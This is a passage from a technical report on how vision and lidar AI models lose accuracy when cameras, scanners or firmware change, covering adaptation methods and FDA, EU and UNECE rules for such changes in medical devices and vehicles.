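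*UniISP*, from the carmaker Li Auto, includes a direct test on an unfamiliar camera. UniISP is a neural network that replaces the ISP. It produces a colour picture for people, such as drivers, to view and also passes information from the raw image directly to the detector. Engineers train it together with the detector, balancing picture quality against detection accuracy.

The test used night photographs from a Sony RX100 VII and a Nikon D750. All these scores are for the Nikon photographs:

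| System | Training photographs | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Detector with raw images | Nikon | 34.2 |
| Detector with ordinary colour images | Nikon | 34.5 |
| RAW-Adapter, an earlier method | Nikon | 36.3 |
| UniISP | Sony | 32.1 |
| UniISP | Nikon | 38.4 |

UniISP was trained without any Nikon photographs but scored only 2.1 points below the raw-image baseline, which was trained on them. The paper describes this as reasonable transfer between sensors, but it doesn't report how an ordinary detector trained on Sony images would score on Nikon images. If that score were also about 32, the transfer couldn't be attributed to UniISP's design.

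UniISP's advantage was largest in poor light, where conventional ISPs discard useful detail. On artificially darkened photographs it scored 85.2, compared with 80.3 for a detector that received raw images after demosaicing only. In normal light the scores were 89.1 and 87.7. Neither UniISP nor RAWild can recover highlights that the sensor has clipped.

The extra processing increases the time per image. RAWild raised it from 7.2 to 10.7 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor. In a test where a network classified every pixel, each image took 238 milliseconds with the largest version of UniISP, nearly three times as long as with demosaicing alone.

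Training on many sensors can also make a model worse on each one. Tanaka and colleagues cite an experiment in which joint training on four public lidar collections lowered a detector's score on all four, in one case from 40.2 to 6.4. Those collections have different labelling rules, which may account for much of the loss. When Tanaka and colleagues combined their own robotaxi and bus recordings, which were labelled by the same rules, the score rose on both vehicles. A company that trains a shared model on a new sensor should still retest the model on all the older sensors.

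### Altering old training data

A carmaker with thousands of labelled recordings can alter them to look as if the new cameras had taken them, then retrain the model on them. This was the least successful remedy in the PreFixer study, but that study used fairly simple image filters. In *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, Embacher, Holtz and colleagues, mostly at Mercedes-Benz, instead rebuilt each scene in 3D.

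CamShift is a set of simulated drives recorded by two groups of six cameras on the same vehicle. One group was placed as it would be on a sport utility vehicle (SUV), and the other as it would be on a small car, 50 cm lower and closer together. The cameras were identical, so CamShift measures the effect of mounting but not the effect of new sensor electronics.

Moving a detector from one group to the other lowered its mAP by 19.6 percentage points on average, more than a third of its original score. The loss varied greatly with the detector's design. These are the scores on images from the small car:

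| Detector | Trained on small-car images | Trained on SUV images | Trained on SUV images redrawn for the small car |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 | 43.1 |
| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 44.8 |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| BEVFormer-S | 56.6 | 48.8 | 50.6 |
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 52.1 |
| Average | 50.3 | 31.8 | 42.5 |

The two BEVFormer detectors lost the least accuracy. They divide the ground around the car into a fixed grid and use the known camera positions to calculate where each grid cell appears in the images, so the calculation changes when a camera moves. PETR and StreamPETR learn more of the relationship between image and position from their training data, and Embacher and colleagues suggest that this makes them depend on the old camera positions.

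To redraw the images, the researchers trained a neural network on each drive to represent the colour and density of every point in the scene. Their software then followed a line from the new camera position through each pixel and combined the colours along it. It used the 3D boxes in the labels to treat moving vehicles and people separately from the background.

Redrawing reduced the average loss on the small car from 18.5 to 7.8 points. Choosing a suitable detector mattered more, since BEVFormer scored higher without redrawn images than the first four detectors did with them.

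BEVDet gained almost nothing, possibly because of flaws in the redrawn images. The researchers redrew the SUV images from their original positions, trained BEVDet on them and tested it on the real simulator images. It scored 24.6, compared with 44.2 after training on the originals. The other detectors lost about 4 to 6 points in the same test, so redrawing can itself cause an input shift.

The method also can only produce a guess at surfaces that no camera recorded, such as the parts of a parked car visible only to a lower camera. It requires a lot of computing. Learning one scene took about 1.5 hours, so all 700 training scenes would take roughly 1,000 hours. A carmaker would still need labelled recordings from the real new vehicle to test the retrained detector, though far fewer than for training one from scratch.

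A similar approach can imitate a new sensor's electronics. In *ReRAW*, Berdan, Besbinar and colleagues (2025) trained a network to turn finished colour pictures into the raw images that a particular camera would have produced. They trained it on several thousand of that camera's raw photographs, each paired with a colour version made by a standard conversion program, and these pairs need no labels.

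Most pixels in a raw image are dark, so a network trained on random patches learns little about bright pixels. Berdan and colleagues therefore selected patches evenly across ten levels of brightness. They then converted tens of thousands of labelled street pictures to raw form and trained detectors on these together with real labelled raw photographs. These detectors did better than ones trained on colour pictures and then adapted to raw images.

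Colour pictures lack some of the information in the original raw image, so the network has to estimate clipped highlights and any texture that the old ISP smoothed away. The network had also learned to reverse the standard conversion program, but the street pictures came from other cameras with their own ISPs. Only a test on real raw images can show whether the resulting errors matter.

### Adapting lidar detectors

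Old lidar recordings are easier to adapt to a lidar with fewer beams than to one with more. Software can imitate a lidar with half as many beams by deleting every second row of points, but to imitate a denser one, it has to add points that the old lidar never measured. It can do this by combining successive scans from a moving vehicle into a detailed 3D model, then calculating where the new lidar's beams would land. This requires accurate specifications for the new lidar, and moving cars leave trails in the model unless the software removes them.

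Rist, Triess and colleagues (2026) used combined scans differently in *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion*. Their network still took a normal sparse scan as input, but they trained it to predict the contents of the denser model made from the combined scans. For points all around the vehicle, it had to predict whether the space was empty or belonged to a road, a car or another type of object. This was meant to teach it the shapes of real surfaces instead of the pattern of one lidar's beams. After training, engineers can drop the prediction of empty space, so the network runs no slower than before.

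The method needs no data from the new lidar. Rist and colleagues tested it on three public collections recorded with different lidars, measuring how well the predicted regions overlapped the true ones. When they trained on nuScenes and tested on Waymo, or the reverse, the method scored 7 to 8 points higher than ordinary training. But it did slightly worse when they trained or tested on the third collection, KITTI. Engineers can't tell in advance which result a new lidar will produce, so they still need a labelled test set.

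Their network also ignores intensity, so a firmware update that rescales reflectivity can't affect it, but the network can't use brightness to find lane markings either.

If a company has recordings from the new lidar but no labels, it can try self-training. *Multi-Modal Assistance for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation on Point Cloud 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which two copies of the old detector serve as a teacher and a student. The student trains on the teacher's detections in the new scans, using them as provisional labels. The student may learn the teacher's mistakes, and the paper's own method reduces this risk by adding labels from camera images of the same scenes. *SimFuse3D* (2026) instead repairs doubtful examples by inserting the measured points of a similar object from the old, labelled data.

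Simple self-training failed on the bus that Tanaka and colleagues studied. They used a larger, slower detector to label the bus recordings, then trained the robotaxi's detector on those labels, which lowered its mAP from 53.1 to 52.0. Scores rose slightly for buses and trucks but fell from 65.0 to 58.6 for pedestrians and from 46.9 to 42.6 for bicycles, probably because the larger detector labelled small objects poorly.

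### Fine-tuning with labelled data

Labels made by people were much more effective. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on examples from the new sensor. Tanaka and colleagues fine-tuned the robotaxi's detector on different shares of the labelled bus recordings:

| Share of bus recordings | mAP | Buses | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1 | 36.4 | 65.0 |
| 10% | 61.8 | 70.9 | 64.5 |
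| 20% | 62.9 | 74.4 | 65.1 |
| 50% | 63.4 | 78.0 | 64.7 |
| 100% | 64.6 | 82.1 | 64.6 |

Using a tenth of the recordings, or at most about 1,300 frames, the detector nearly matched the score of 62.0 from one trained from scratch on all of them. The extra examples of buses may explain part of the gain. A few labelled photographs also helped a lot in the study of tangerine peel.

The best result, 65.6, came from training on both vehicles' recordings and then fine-tuning only the middle layers of the network on the bus recordings. The layers that first process the points and those that produce the final boxes stayed fixed. Fine-tuning every layer did nearly as well, at 65.1.

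Fine-tuning can raise the average score while making the model worse at something important, such as detecting pedestrians. That best version scored 62.6 on pedestrians, while the original robotaxi detector scored 65.0. A company that checked only the average would miss this drop. Fine-tuning may also reduce accuracy on the old sensor, but Tanaka and colleagues report each fine-tuned detector's results only on the vehicle they tuned it for. An operator with both vehicles might therefore need to maintain and test two versions.

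In the simulated car, fine-tuning worked less well than PreFixer and depended more on the amount of data. Reducing the new images from 50,000 to 5,000 shortened the average distance by 17.7 metres. The car's network had to learn steering from a transformed view, while the bus and the robotaxi both supplied points in the same 3D space, which may make adaptation easier.

### Choosing camera settings to suit the model

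Automatic exposure is designed to produce pictures that look good to people. Baek and colleagues developed Lens, which instead chooses camera settings that suit the model. The camera photographs a scene several times with different combinations of gain, shutter speed and aperture. The model classifies every photograph, and Lens keeps the one with the highest confidence score. The method needs no labels and doesn't change the model.

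They tested Lens with 12 classifiers on their two collections of rephotographed pictures, with 27 combinations of settings for each picture. These are the average accuracies:

| Choice of settings | Pictures on a screen | Printed pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 59.8% | 34.4% |
| Best single setting for all pictures | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Lens | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| Best setting for each picture, chosen with the correct answers | 95.4% | 77.3% |

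On the prints, Lens was only slightly better than one well-chosen fixed setting. A company with some labelled test pictures could find such a setting once and avoid taking several photographs each time.

Baek and colleagues also tried three methods that adapt a classifier to new images without labels, mainly by recalculating the averages it uses to scale its internal values. On the screen pictures, these methods lowered the accuracy of a small classifier, ResNet-18, from 39.2% to between 30.7% and 34.2%. On the prints, they raised it from 13.1% to between 15.8% and 20.0%. Lens reached 73.8% on the screen pictures and 34.6% on the prints. A shorter exposure can record a face or a label that would otherwise be lost in glare, whereas adjusting the scale of the picture's values can't restore it.

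All 27 photographs take 2.41 seconds to capture, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 48 metres. Using only the 18 fastest settings cuts the time to 0.16 seconds and the distance to about 3 metres. With only those settings, ResNet-18's accuracy barely changed on the screen pictures but fell from 34.6% to 25.1% on the prints, because dimly lit prints often need a longer exposure.

Lens also relies on confidence, which can be high when the answer is wrong, a limitation that Baek and colleagues list. It matters more for a system that raises alarms than for their test, in which every picture showed a known type of object. Suppose an empty scene has a 2% chance of scoring above the decision threshold in any one photograph. If 27 photographs were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 42%. Photographs of the same scene are not independent, so the real figure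 would be lower, but a threshold set on single photographs would no longer be reliable.

Baek and colleagues did not test Lens on a replacement camera. A new camera may offer different settings, so a company would have to measure accuracy and delay again. Inspecting the chosen photographs would help little, since some that worked best for the classifiers looked far too dark or too bright to people.

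## How medical device rules treat a new camera or scanner version

A company that adapts a medical AI to a new camera may also need a regulator's permission to sell the adapted version. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical image analysis software as a medical device. Many of these products reach the market through a premarket notification called a 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. If no suitable comparison product exists, the maker can use a route called De Novo.

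A federal regulation, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), covers later changes. The maker must submit a new notification for a major change in intended use, or for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" (FDA, 2025, letter to the company Artera). Examples in the letter include significant changes in design, material, chemical composition, energy source and manufacturing process. If a company skips a required notification, its product is legally adulterated and misbranded.

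Because the test is whether a change could matter, the maker has to decide before anyone has measured a loss of performance. The rule also applies only to changes in the product itself, and the camera usually comes from another company. For some AI products, the FDA deals with this by naming the permitted cameras in the indications for use, the official statement of what a device is for, so adding a camera requires changing that statement.

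### EyeArt and a third camera

Eyenuk's EyeArt examines photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease. Its indications used to name two cameras, the Canon CR-2 AF and CR-2 Plus AF. In 2023 the FDA cleared Eyenuk to add the Topcon NW400, and the summary published with the decision describes the evidence (FDA, 2023).

Eyenuk had also updated EyeArt's software from version 2.1.0 to 2.2.0, with a new image quality check and live feedback for the photographer. It ran two studies because comparing the old software on a Canon camera with the new software on a Topcon would not have shown which change caused any difference.

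The first compared the old and new software on the same stored photographs of 1,310 eyes from an earlier trial. For more than mild disease, sensitivity was 94.4% with the old software and 95.1% with the new, and specificity was 86.3% with the old and 86.1% with the new. The new software therefore made little difference.

For the second study, staff at six sites photographed the same people with both makes of camera and used the new software throughout. None of the sites had supplied training data. Specialists at the University of Wisconsin graded separate, wider photographs of each eye without seeing EyeArt's results, so their diagnoses did not favour either camera, as they may have in the Turkish study of EyeCheckup. The analysis covered 336 eyes of 171 people:

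| | Canon | Topcon |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease: sensitivity | 95.9% (70 of 73) | 94.4% (68 of 72) |
| 95% interval | 90.4–100% | 88.3–98.8% |
| More than mild disease: specificity | 86.4% (216 of 250) | 91.1% (226 of 248) |
| 95% interval | 81.2–91.1% | 86.8–94.8% |
| Sight-threatening disease: sensitivity | 96.8% (30 of 31) | 96.8% (30 of 31) |
| Sight-threatening disease: specificity | 91.7% (266 of 290) | 91.6% (263 of 287) |

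The largest difference favours the new Topcon camera, which led to 22 false alarms for more than mild disease, compared with 34 for the Canon. These figures leave out eyes for which EyeArt gave no result. If those eyes are counted as errors, sensitivity for more than mild disease is 94.6% with the Canon and 91.9% with the Topcon, and the gap grows from 1.5 percentage points to 2.7.

The FDA summary also measures how often the two cameras led to the same answer. For eyes without more than mild disease, it uses average negative agreement:

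agreement = 2 × eyes cleared on both cameras / (eyes cleared on Canon + eyes cleared on Topcon)

Agreement was 95.0% (92.7% to 97.1%). EyeArt cleared 216 of these eyes on the Canon and 226 on the Topcon, or 442 clearances in total, so 95.0% agreement means it cleared about 210 eyes on both cameras and about 22 on only one. The instability is about 9%, nearly twice the difference in specificity. Among diseased eyes, agreement was 97.1% (93.8% to 99.7%), which means four eyes got conflicting answers.

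Some of this disagreement would occur without a change of camera. Negative agreement was 98.9% when one operator photographed the same eyes repeatedly with one Topcon camera, and 97.2% when three operators each used a different Topcon. Agreement between makes was lower, at 95.0%, but the interval for the 97.2% figure is 92.3% to 100%, which includes 95.0%, so changing the make may add little disagreement.

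### How small a loss could the trial detect?

The summary gives no power calculation and no equivalence margin (the largest loss the researchers would accept as harmless). The published counts are enough for a rough estimate.

Both cameras photographed the same eyes, so only eyes with conflicting results show which camera is better. If the cameras are equally good, each conflict is equally likely to favor either one. Five conflicts that all go against the Topcon would give a p-value of 0.06, and six would give 0.03. With 72 diseased eyes, the smallest loss of sensitivity that could be statistically significant at the usual 5% level is therefore six eyes, or about 8 percentage points.

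By chance, the test will often miss a loss that is only just large enough for it to detect. For an 80% chance of seeing at least six such eyes, the true loss would have to be about 11 points. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the Topcon never catches a case the Canon misses and that a person's two eyes are independent.

The trial is therefore good evidence against a severe failure on the new camera, but it can't rule out a loss of 7 or 8 points. If the cameras are equally good and produce conflicting results as often as they did in the trial, Eyenuk would need about 175 diseased eyes to have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of 5 points. Since 22% of the eyes in the trial had more than mild disease, Eyenuk would have to test both eyes of about 400 people. Ruling out a loss of 2.5 points would take four times as many.

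EyeArt's indications name camera models, and the device description adds a field of view of 45 degrees and a minimum resolution of 1.69 megapixels. Neither specifies the camera's firmware. If Canon retuned the image processing in the CR-2 AF, the camera would still be one of the named models, although EyeArt's input might have changed.

### Predetermined change control plans

A new trial and submission for every camera takes time, so the FDA lets makers submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with a device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out the listed changes without another submission. Congress provided for these plans in section 515C of the main US law on medical devices. They are meant for changes that would otherwise require a new submission, and officials explain in a webinar on the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025) that they are optional.

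A plan has three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance that the device should have afterwards.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model if necessary, test it and release the update. It includes the results the device must achieve.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, and explains how the tests reduce the risks.

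For example, a maker of mammography AI might list future software versions of an X-ray machine its product already supports. Its protocol could require engineers to process the same 1,000 raw exposures with the old and new machine software, and allow the update only if the AI's sensitivity falls by no more than 2 percentage points. The impact assessment would cover missed cancers and unnecessary recalls.

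The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) lists "different makes, models, or versions of a data/imaging acquisition system" among the changes suitable for a plan. Because the list includes "versions", a maker can plan for updates to existing scanners as well as for new ones.

The FDA issued a new version of the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. It has the same title and recommends the same three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report that it also contains a decision flowchart and example scenarios. The scenario details below come from the 2024 text. The guidance is advice on how to satisfy the law, and a company may propose another way.

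A plan can also include local changes, which the maker applies only at certain sites, but it must describe the conditions that justify them. This would suit a product like the mammography AI in Aberdeen, which needed a different decision threshold for each version of the X-ray software. Without a plan, the maker would have to judge whether each new threshold required a submission.

### More phones, but not a thermal camera

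In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, an AI analyses photographs of skin lesions to help primary care staff with diagnosis. Its maker has validated it with one specific camera and wants to extend its use to smartphones and tablets. The authorised plan sets minimum specifications for those devices' cameras and a minimum performance for the AI.

The maker then tests two more smartphones. Both meet the camera specifications, and the AI's performance on them is statistically equivalent to its original performance. The maker can release the update without a new submission, but it has to change the labelling, tell users which phones are compatible and keep a record.

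The same maker needs a new submission to use a thermal camera, because the plan did not include that technology. It also needs one for a version that patients use themselves, even with a permitted phone, because patient use creates risks that the plan did not cover.

The performance test matters more than the camera specifications, because Kim and colleagues found that accuracy can fall sharply even between two phones from the same maker. The phone's maker can also change the image processing after the test. The example does not cover such an update, so a thorough plan would include the phone's software version and when to repeat the test.

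DERM, a real product that analyses skin lesions for signs of cancer, has a similar restriction. According to NICE, the body that assesses health technologies for England's health service, staff must photograph lesions with approved hardware, such as a smartphone with a magnifying skin lens and an attachment kit. DERM's British maker, Skin Analytics, states in its *DERM Instructions for Use* (2026) that the product complies with UK and EU device rules.

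### New X-ray machines

In another hypothetical example, software checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves the urgent ones up the radiologist's queue. Its maker has validated it for specific X-ray machines. The plan allows the maker to retrain the model to detect more misplaced tubes and to add other machines. The maker does both, and doesn't need a new submission because the software's performance on the new machines is statistically equivalent to its performance on the original ones. Training the model to detect a collapsed lung as well would require a new submission.

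To show that two machines are "statistically equivalent", the maker has to choose a margin in advance and test enough patients to show that any loss in performance is smaller than that margin. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a trial with only 20 diseased patients would rarely find one even between a good and a poor machine.

Losses can also add up if a maker may compare each new machine with the last one it added. If each may be 3 points worse, four additions could lower performance by 12 points. The skin example avoids this by comparing new phones with the original performance. The X-ray example compares new machines with "previously compatible" ones, which could include machines added under the plan. A separate rule limits the problem. When a company later submits a new device based on its similarity to one with a plan, it must compare the new device with the version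 that existed before any changes under the plan.

A maker also loses the benefit of the plan if it does not follow the protocol. In an example about ventilators, the maker retrains its model as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard, so it needs a new submission even though the change was on the list. The same could happen to a company that planned to test a scanner against biopsy results but could obtain only radiologists' opinions.

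### A real plan for new slide scanners

On 31 July 2025 the FDA authorised ArteraAI Prostate with a plan specifically for new imaging hardware. The device analyses digital scans of biopsy slides and estimates a man's ten-year risk that prostate cancer will spread or kill him. The FDA's decision summary describes tests on one scanner, the Philips Ultra Fast. Artera can add other FDA-cleared scanners after assessing each one as the plan prescribes. The FDA also requires the labelling of this type of device to include information on its inputs, such as scanners, and to describe situations in which it may fail.

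A second Artera product, ArteraAI Breast, has a similar plan that also covers new file formats. The product estimates the risk that breast cancer will spread after surgery. The FDA (2026) lists it as cleared on 4 May 2026, about four and a half months after receiving the submission. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the product includes a test of two scanners, the Philips and a Leica Aperio GT450 DX.

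Three laboratories each scanned slides from 50 patients on five days with both scanners, which gave 15 scores per patient on each scanner. The AI assigns patients to a low-risk or high-risk group based on whether their score exceeds a threshold, which appears to be near 30. On the Philips, 25 patients were usually in the low-risk group and 25 in the high-risk group, compared with 26 and 24 on the Leica.

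These totals suggest that one patient changed group, but the individual results show that three did:

| Patient | Philips: average score | Philips: group | Leica: average score | Leica: group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30.4 | low in 53% of scans | 33.6 | high in all scans |
| 26 | 31.6 | high in 87% | 28.3 | low in all scans |
| 27 | 33.3 | high in 93% | 29.3 | low in all scans |
| 30 | 39.7 | high in all scans | 31.0 | high in 60% |

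Patient 30 usually stayed in the high-risk group, but the patient's average score fell by almost 9 points. All 16 patients with the highest scores on the Philips scored lower on the Leica, by about 2.5 points on average. For most patients, scores from repeated scans on the same scanner varied by less than 1 point.

A change of group could affect treatment. In Artera's main study of 1,271 patients, cancer had spread within five years in an estimated 0.9% of the low-risk group and 8.7% of the high-risk group. But the patients who changed groups had scores close to the threshold, so their risks may have differed less than these averages. The researchers also deliberately included patients near the threshold, so fewer people might change groups in ordinary use.

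Both scanners had their own FDA clearance, but the same slides produced different scores on each. This is why Artera's plan requires an assessment of each additional scanner, even if the FDA has already cleared it.

### When the scanner's maker issues the update

So far the AI's maker has made the change, but in Aberdeen the maker of the X-ray machines changed their software and the AI stayed the same. Similar updates are becoming common for computed tomography (CT) scanners, which measure X-rays passing through the body from many angles and use software to reconstruct an image. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Qurashi, 2026) describes how makers have moved from simple formulas to neural networks for reconstructing images. The networks reduce noise, so hospitals can use less radiation. At strong settings, the networks may also remove subtle findings or add structures that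 don't exist, and they can alter the performance of other AI that analyses the images.

Suppose a hospital installs such an update on a scanner whose images go to an AI that looks for lung tumours. Under the US rule, the scanner's maker has to consider whether the update could significantly affect the scanner's safety or effectiveness. The maker might test whether radiologists can read the new images, as the specialists in Aberdeen could, without testing any other company's AI. The AI's maker has nothing to submit because it hasn't changed its product. If the AI's indications name only the scanner model, the hospital is still using the AI as permitted.

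US reporting rules apply mainly after harm. Under 21 CFR 803, device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Hospitals must report device-related deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. A sudden rise in false alarms would probably not count as a serious injury. A missed tumour might, but staff would first have to discover it and suspect the AI, and they might not connect it with a scanner update months earlier.

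### The EU's device regulation and AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also places most duties on makers. The maker of the AI must monitor it after sale and report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. If the maker changes the AI in a way that could affect safety or performance, it generally has to consult its notified body, the independent organisation that certified the device. A device meant to work with other equipment must work with it safely, which gives the AI's maker a reason to find out about scanner updates. Under the regulation, EU countries must encourage healthcare staff to report incidents, and national law may require staff to do so.

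The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes medical AI that needs a notified body's assessment. As adopted, it requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if it is made after release, the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment, and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. Planned changes can therefore avoid a new assessment, much as they can under a US plan.

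A scanner update does not fit this definition well. It may make the AI less accurate, and the Act requires accuracy, but the scanner's maker has changed the AI's input, not the AI system. However, if the scanner's own software uses a neural network to reconstruct images, that network may itself be a high-risk AI system, and replacing it could be a substantial modification of the scanner.

A hospital that tries to fix the problem itself could take on the duties of a maker, because under the Act anyone who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider. This could apply to a hospital that changes the AI's decision threshold without the maker's approval or puts its own image converter in front of the model. It is safer for the maker to supply the new threshold or to include adjustable thresholds in the original assessment.

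To the extent that hospitals control an AI system's input data, the Act requires them to ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. They must also monitor the system and inform its provider of risks. It is debatable whether a hospital controls the data when a scanner's maker installs a compulsory update.

These duties do not apply yet. According to *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* (Kumar and Blaivas, 2026), the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated medical devices. Until then, the device regulation and national law determine who is responsible.

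The table shows the main duties after a scanner update that leaves the AI unchanged:

| Rules | Scanner's maker | AI's maker | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | assess the update's effect on the scanner; report harm | report harm linked to the AI | report deaths and serious injuries |
| EU device regulation | assess the update; monitor the scanner; report serious incidents | monitor the AI; report serious incidents | depends on national law |
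| EU AI Act, from August 2028 | extra duties if the scanner contains high-risk AI | monitor the AI's performance | monitor the AI; check inputs it controls; inform the provider |

None of these rules clearly requires anyone to test the AI with the new scanner software before the hospital uses the two together. The AI's maker knows the model best but may not know about the update, and the scanner's maker may not know which AI products analyse its images. Only the hospital is sure to have both products, but it may lack the staff and data to test them properly.

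### What a hospital can do

Hospitals can close part of this gap themselves. Kumar and Blaivas recommend that they name an owner for each AI model, keep an inventory of the versions in use, and monitor performance against limits set in advance. They also recommend that hospitals record which model version contributed to each examination and have a procedure for accepting or declining the AI maker's updates. This advice comes from two specialists, not a professional body.

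The record would also need to include the scanner's software version and settings to explain a jump in recalls like the one in Aberdeen. The hospital can use its purchase contracts to ask the scanner's maker for advance notice of updates and the AI's maker for a list of tested scanner versions.

Qurashi calls for continuing quality checks, clear management of software versions and a way to return to conventional reconstruction. Such checks are easier in CT than in photography, because a scanner can reconstruct the same measurements more than once while it still has the raw data. Staff could reconstruct 200 recent scans with both the old and new software and run the AI on both sets, without exposing patients to more radiation. If the results differed too much, the hospital could send images from the new software to its radiologists and keep sending images from the old software to the AI until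 its maker had tested the update.

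## How vehicle and aircraft rules treat sensor and firmware changes

A hospital may run one company's AI on images from another company's scanner without either company testing the two together. A carmaker, however, is responsible for the finished vehicle, even if it bought the camera and the perception software from different suppliers. It therefore has good reason to track changes to both, but its legal duties after a change depend on the country.

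### Type approval and automated lane keeping

European countries, Japan and many others use type approval. An authority examines a manufacturer's documents and a representative vehicle, then certifies the design. The manufacturer can then build any number of matching vehicles. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) sets out the procedure for cars, lorries and trailers sold in the European Union. Many of the technical requirements come from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle regulations also apply well outside Europe.

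UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) deals directly with sensors. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, brakes and accelerates for long periods without further commands from the driver. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the system's maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h.

Under Regulation 157, the car's sensors must cover its own lane and the lanes on either side. The manufacturer declares how far ahead they can detect another road user, and an independent test laboratory, called a technical service, checks the figure on a track. The distance must be at least 46 metres for a top speed of 60 km/h. The manufacturer must also show that wear and ageing won't reduce the sensors' performance below the required minimum.

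These requirements concern what the whole system detects. The regulation sets no limits for black level, noise or tone curve, and no minimum accuracy for the neural network.

### Replacing the camera

Suppose a carmaker switches to a new front camera halfway through production of a car with automated lane keeping. The approval documents describe the sensing system and its components, so the carmaker has to report the change. The authority then has three options:

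| Decision | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | the recorded details have changed, but an appreciable adverse effect is unlikely | the authority updates the documents |
| Extension | the change also requires new tests or inspections, or alters the main approval form | the authority extends the existing approval |
| New approval | the authority decides that the changed vehicle needs its own approval | the carmaker applies again |

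The choice between a revision and an extension depends largely on whether the authority expects the new camera to affect performance. A different black level or colour response could reduce the network's accuracy even if the old and new cameras have the same resolution and field of view, so the authority would need to see results from the network itself to judge whether a revision is reasonable.

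Track tests can fail to reveal a serious drop in detection. Suppose the car detected a pedestrian target in 99.9% of approaches with the old camera but detects it in only 99% with the new one. It now misses the target ten times as often, yet it has an 82% chance of passing 20 test approaches without a miss. Ruling out a miss rate of 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 approaches without a miss. A comparison of the two cameras on thousands of recorded scenes would be much more informative, and it could be part of the manufacturer's safety evidence, which the authority also audits.

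When a manufacturer changes a camera during production, cars already on the road keep the old one, so the same model exists with two kinds of hardware. UNECE's experts are considering a plan to address this by amending 13 regulations, including those on automated lane keeping and emergency braking. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises the plan in *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026). Manufacturers could apply for a separate approval when hardware changes during production. They would also have to give the technical service information on hardware and software "influencing performance". This would include a camera and its ISP, but only if the manufacturer recognised their influence. The experts discussed the plan in September 2026 and have not adopted it.

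Type approval governs the vehicles a manufacturer builds, so a garage that fits a different camera after an accident does not go through this procedure.

### Updating the camera's firmware

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) covers software updates, whether a garage installs them or the car downloads them. The European Union requires compliance with it for type approval. The regulation's definition of an update includes "a change of the configuration parameters", so the rules also cover retuning an image signal processor without changing its code.

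Suppose the carmaker keeps the camera but wants to replace firmware 4.1 with version 4.2, which brightens the shadows. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The carmaker identifies the old and new software versions and the hardware they run on.
2. It identifies "any interdependencies of the updated system with other systems". The perception network depends on the camera, so it belongs on this list.
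3. It assesses whether the update affects any type approval. Among other things, it must consider whether "test results no longer cover the vehicle after modification".
4. If the update does affect an approval, the carmaker goes to the authority before releasing it. Otherwise it can release the update without asking.
5. It records the purpose of the update, the systems affected, any approval it sought and confirmation that the update passed its tests.

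The third step matters most, and the carmaker carries it out itself. Regulation 156 doesn't specify how much the images may change before the tests have to be repeated, so engineers could reach different conclusions. A strict engineer would argue that the lane-keeping tests used images from version 4.1 and so no longer cover the car. Another might run a few checks, find that the car still detects a target at 46 metres and conclude that the old results are still valid. The regulation refers only to "relevant hardware components of a type approved system" and never mentions cameras or sensors.

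Still, the second step would have been useful in Aberdeen. Nobody there had to list the mammography AI as dependent on the X-ray machine's software. A carmaker must have a process for finding such dependencies, and the authority can ask to see it.

Authorities mainly audit the manufacturer's update management system rather than individual updates. They certify the system for up to three years but can check compliance at any time. If a carmaker wrongly decides that an update doesn't affect an approval, the authority might not find out until the next audit.

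### What the identification number reveals

Regulation 156 also introduced an identifier called the RX Software Identification Number (RXSWIN). The X stands for a regulation's number, so the software relevant to automated lane keeping has an R157SWIN. One identifier can cover the software on several of the car's computers.

For example, the identifier "R157-A" might stand for camera firmware 4.1, perception network 7.0 and steering software 5.2. If camera firmware 4.2 requires an extension of the approval, the carmaker assigns a new identifier, such as "R157-B". Otherwise, the carmaker keeps "R157-A" and updates the list of software versions it stands for. Law Insider's *Rx Software Identification Number (RXSWIN) definition* gives a similar example of a braking system whose number changes when an update leads to an extension.

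Two cars with the same RXSWIN can therefore run different camera firmware. An investigator who wants to know whether an update caused a rise in missed pedestrians needs the full list of versions, which the manufacturer keeps in a register. Japan has asked whether only the authority that granted an approval can see this register, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures*. If so, because countries accept each other's approvals, a car may be driven in a country whose authority cannot see its register.

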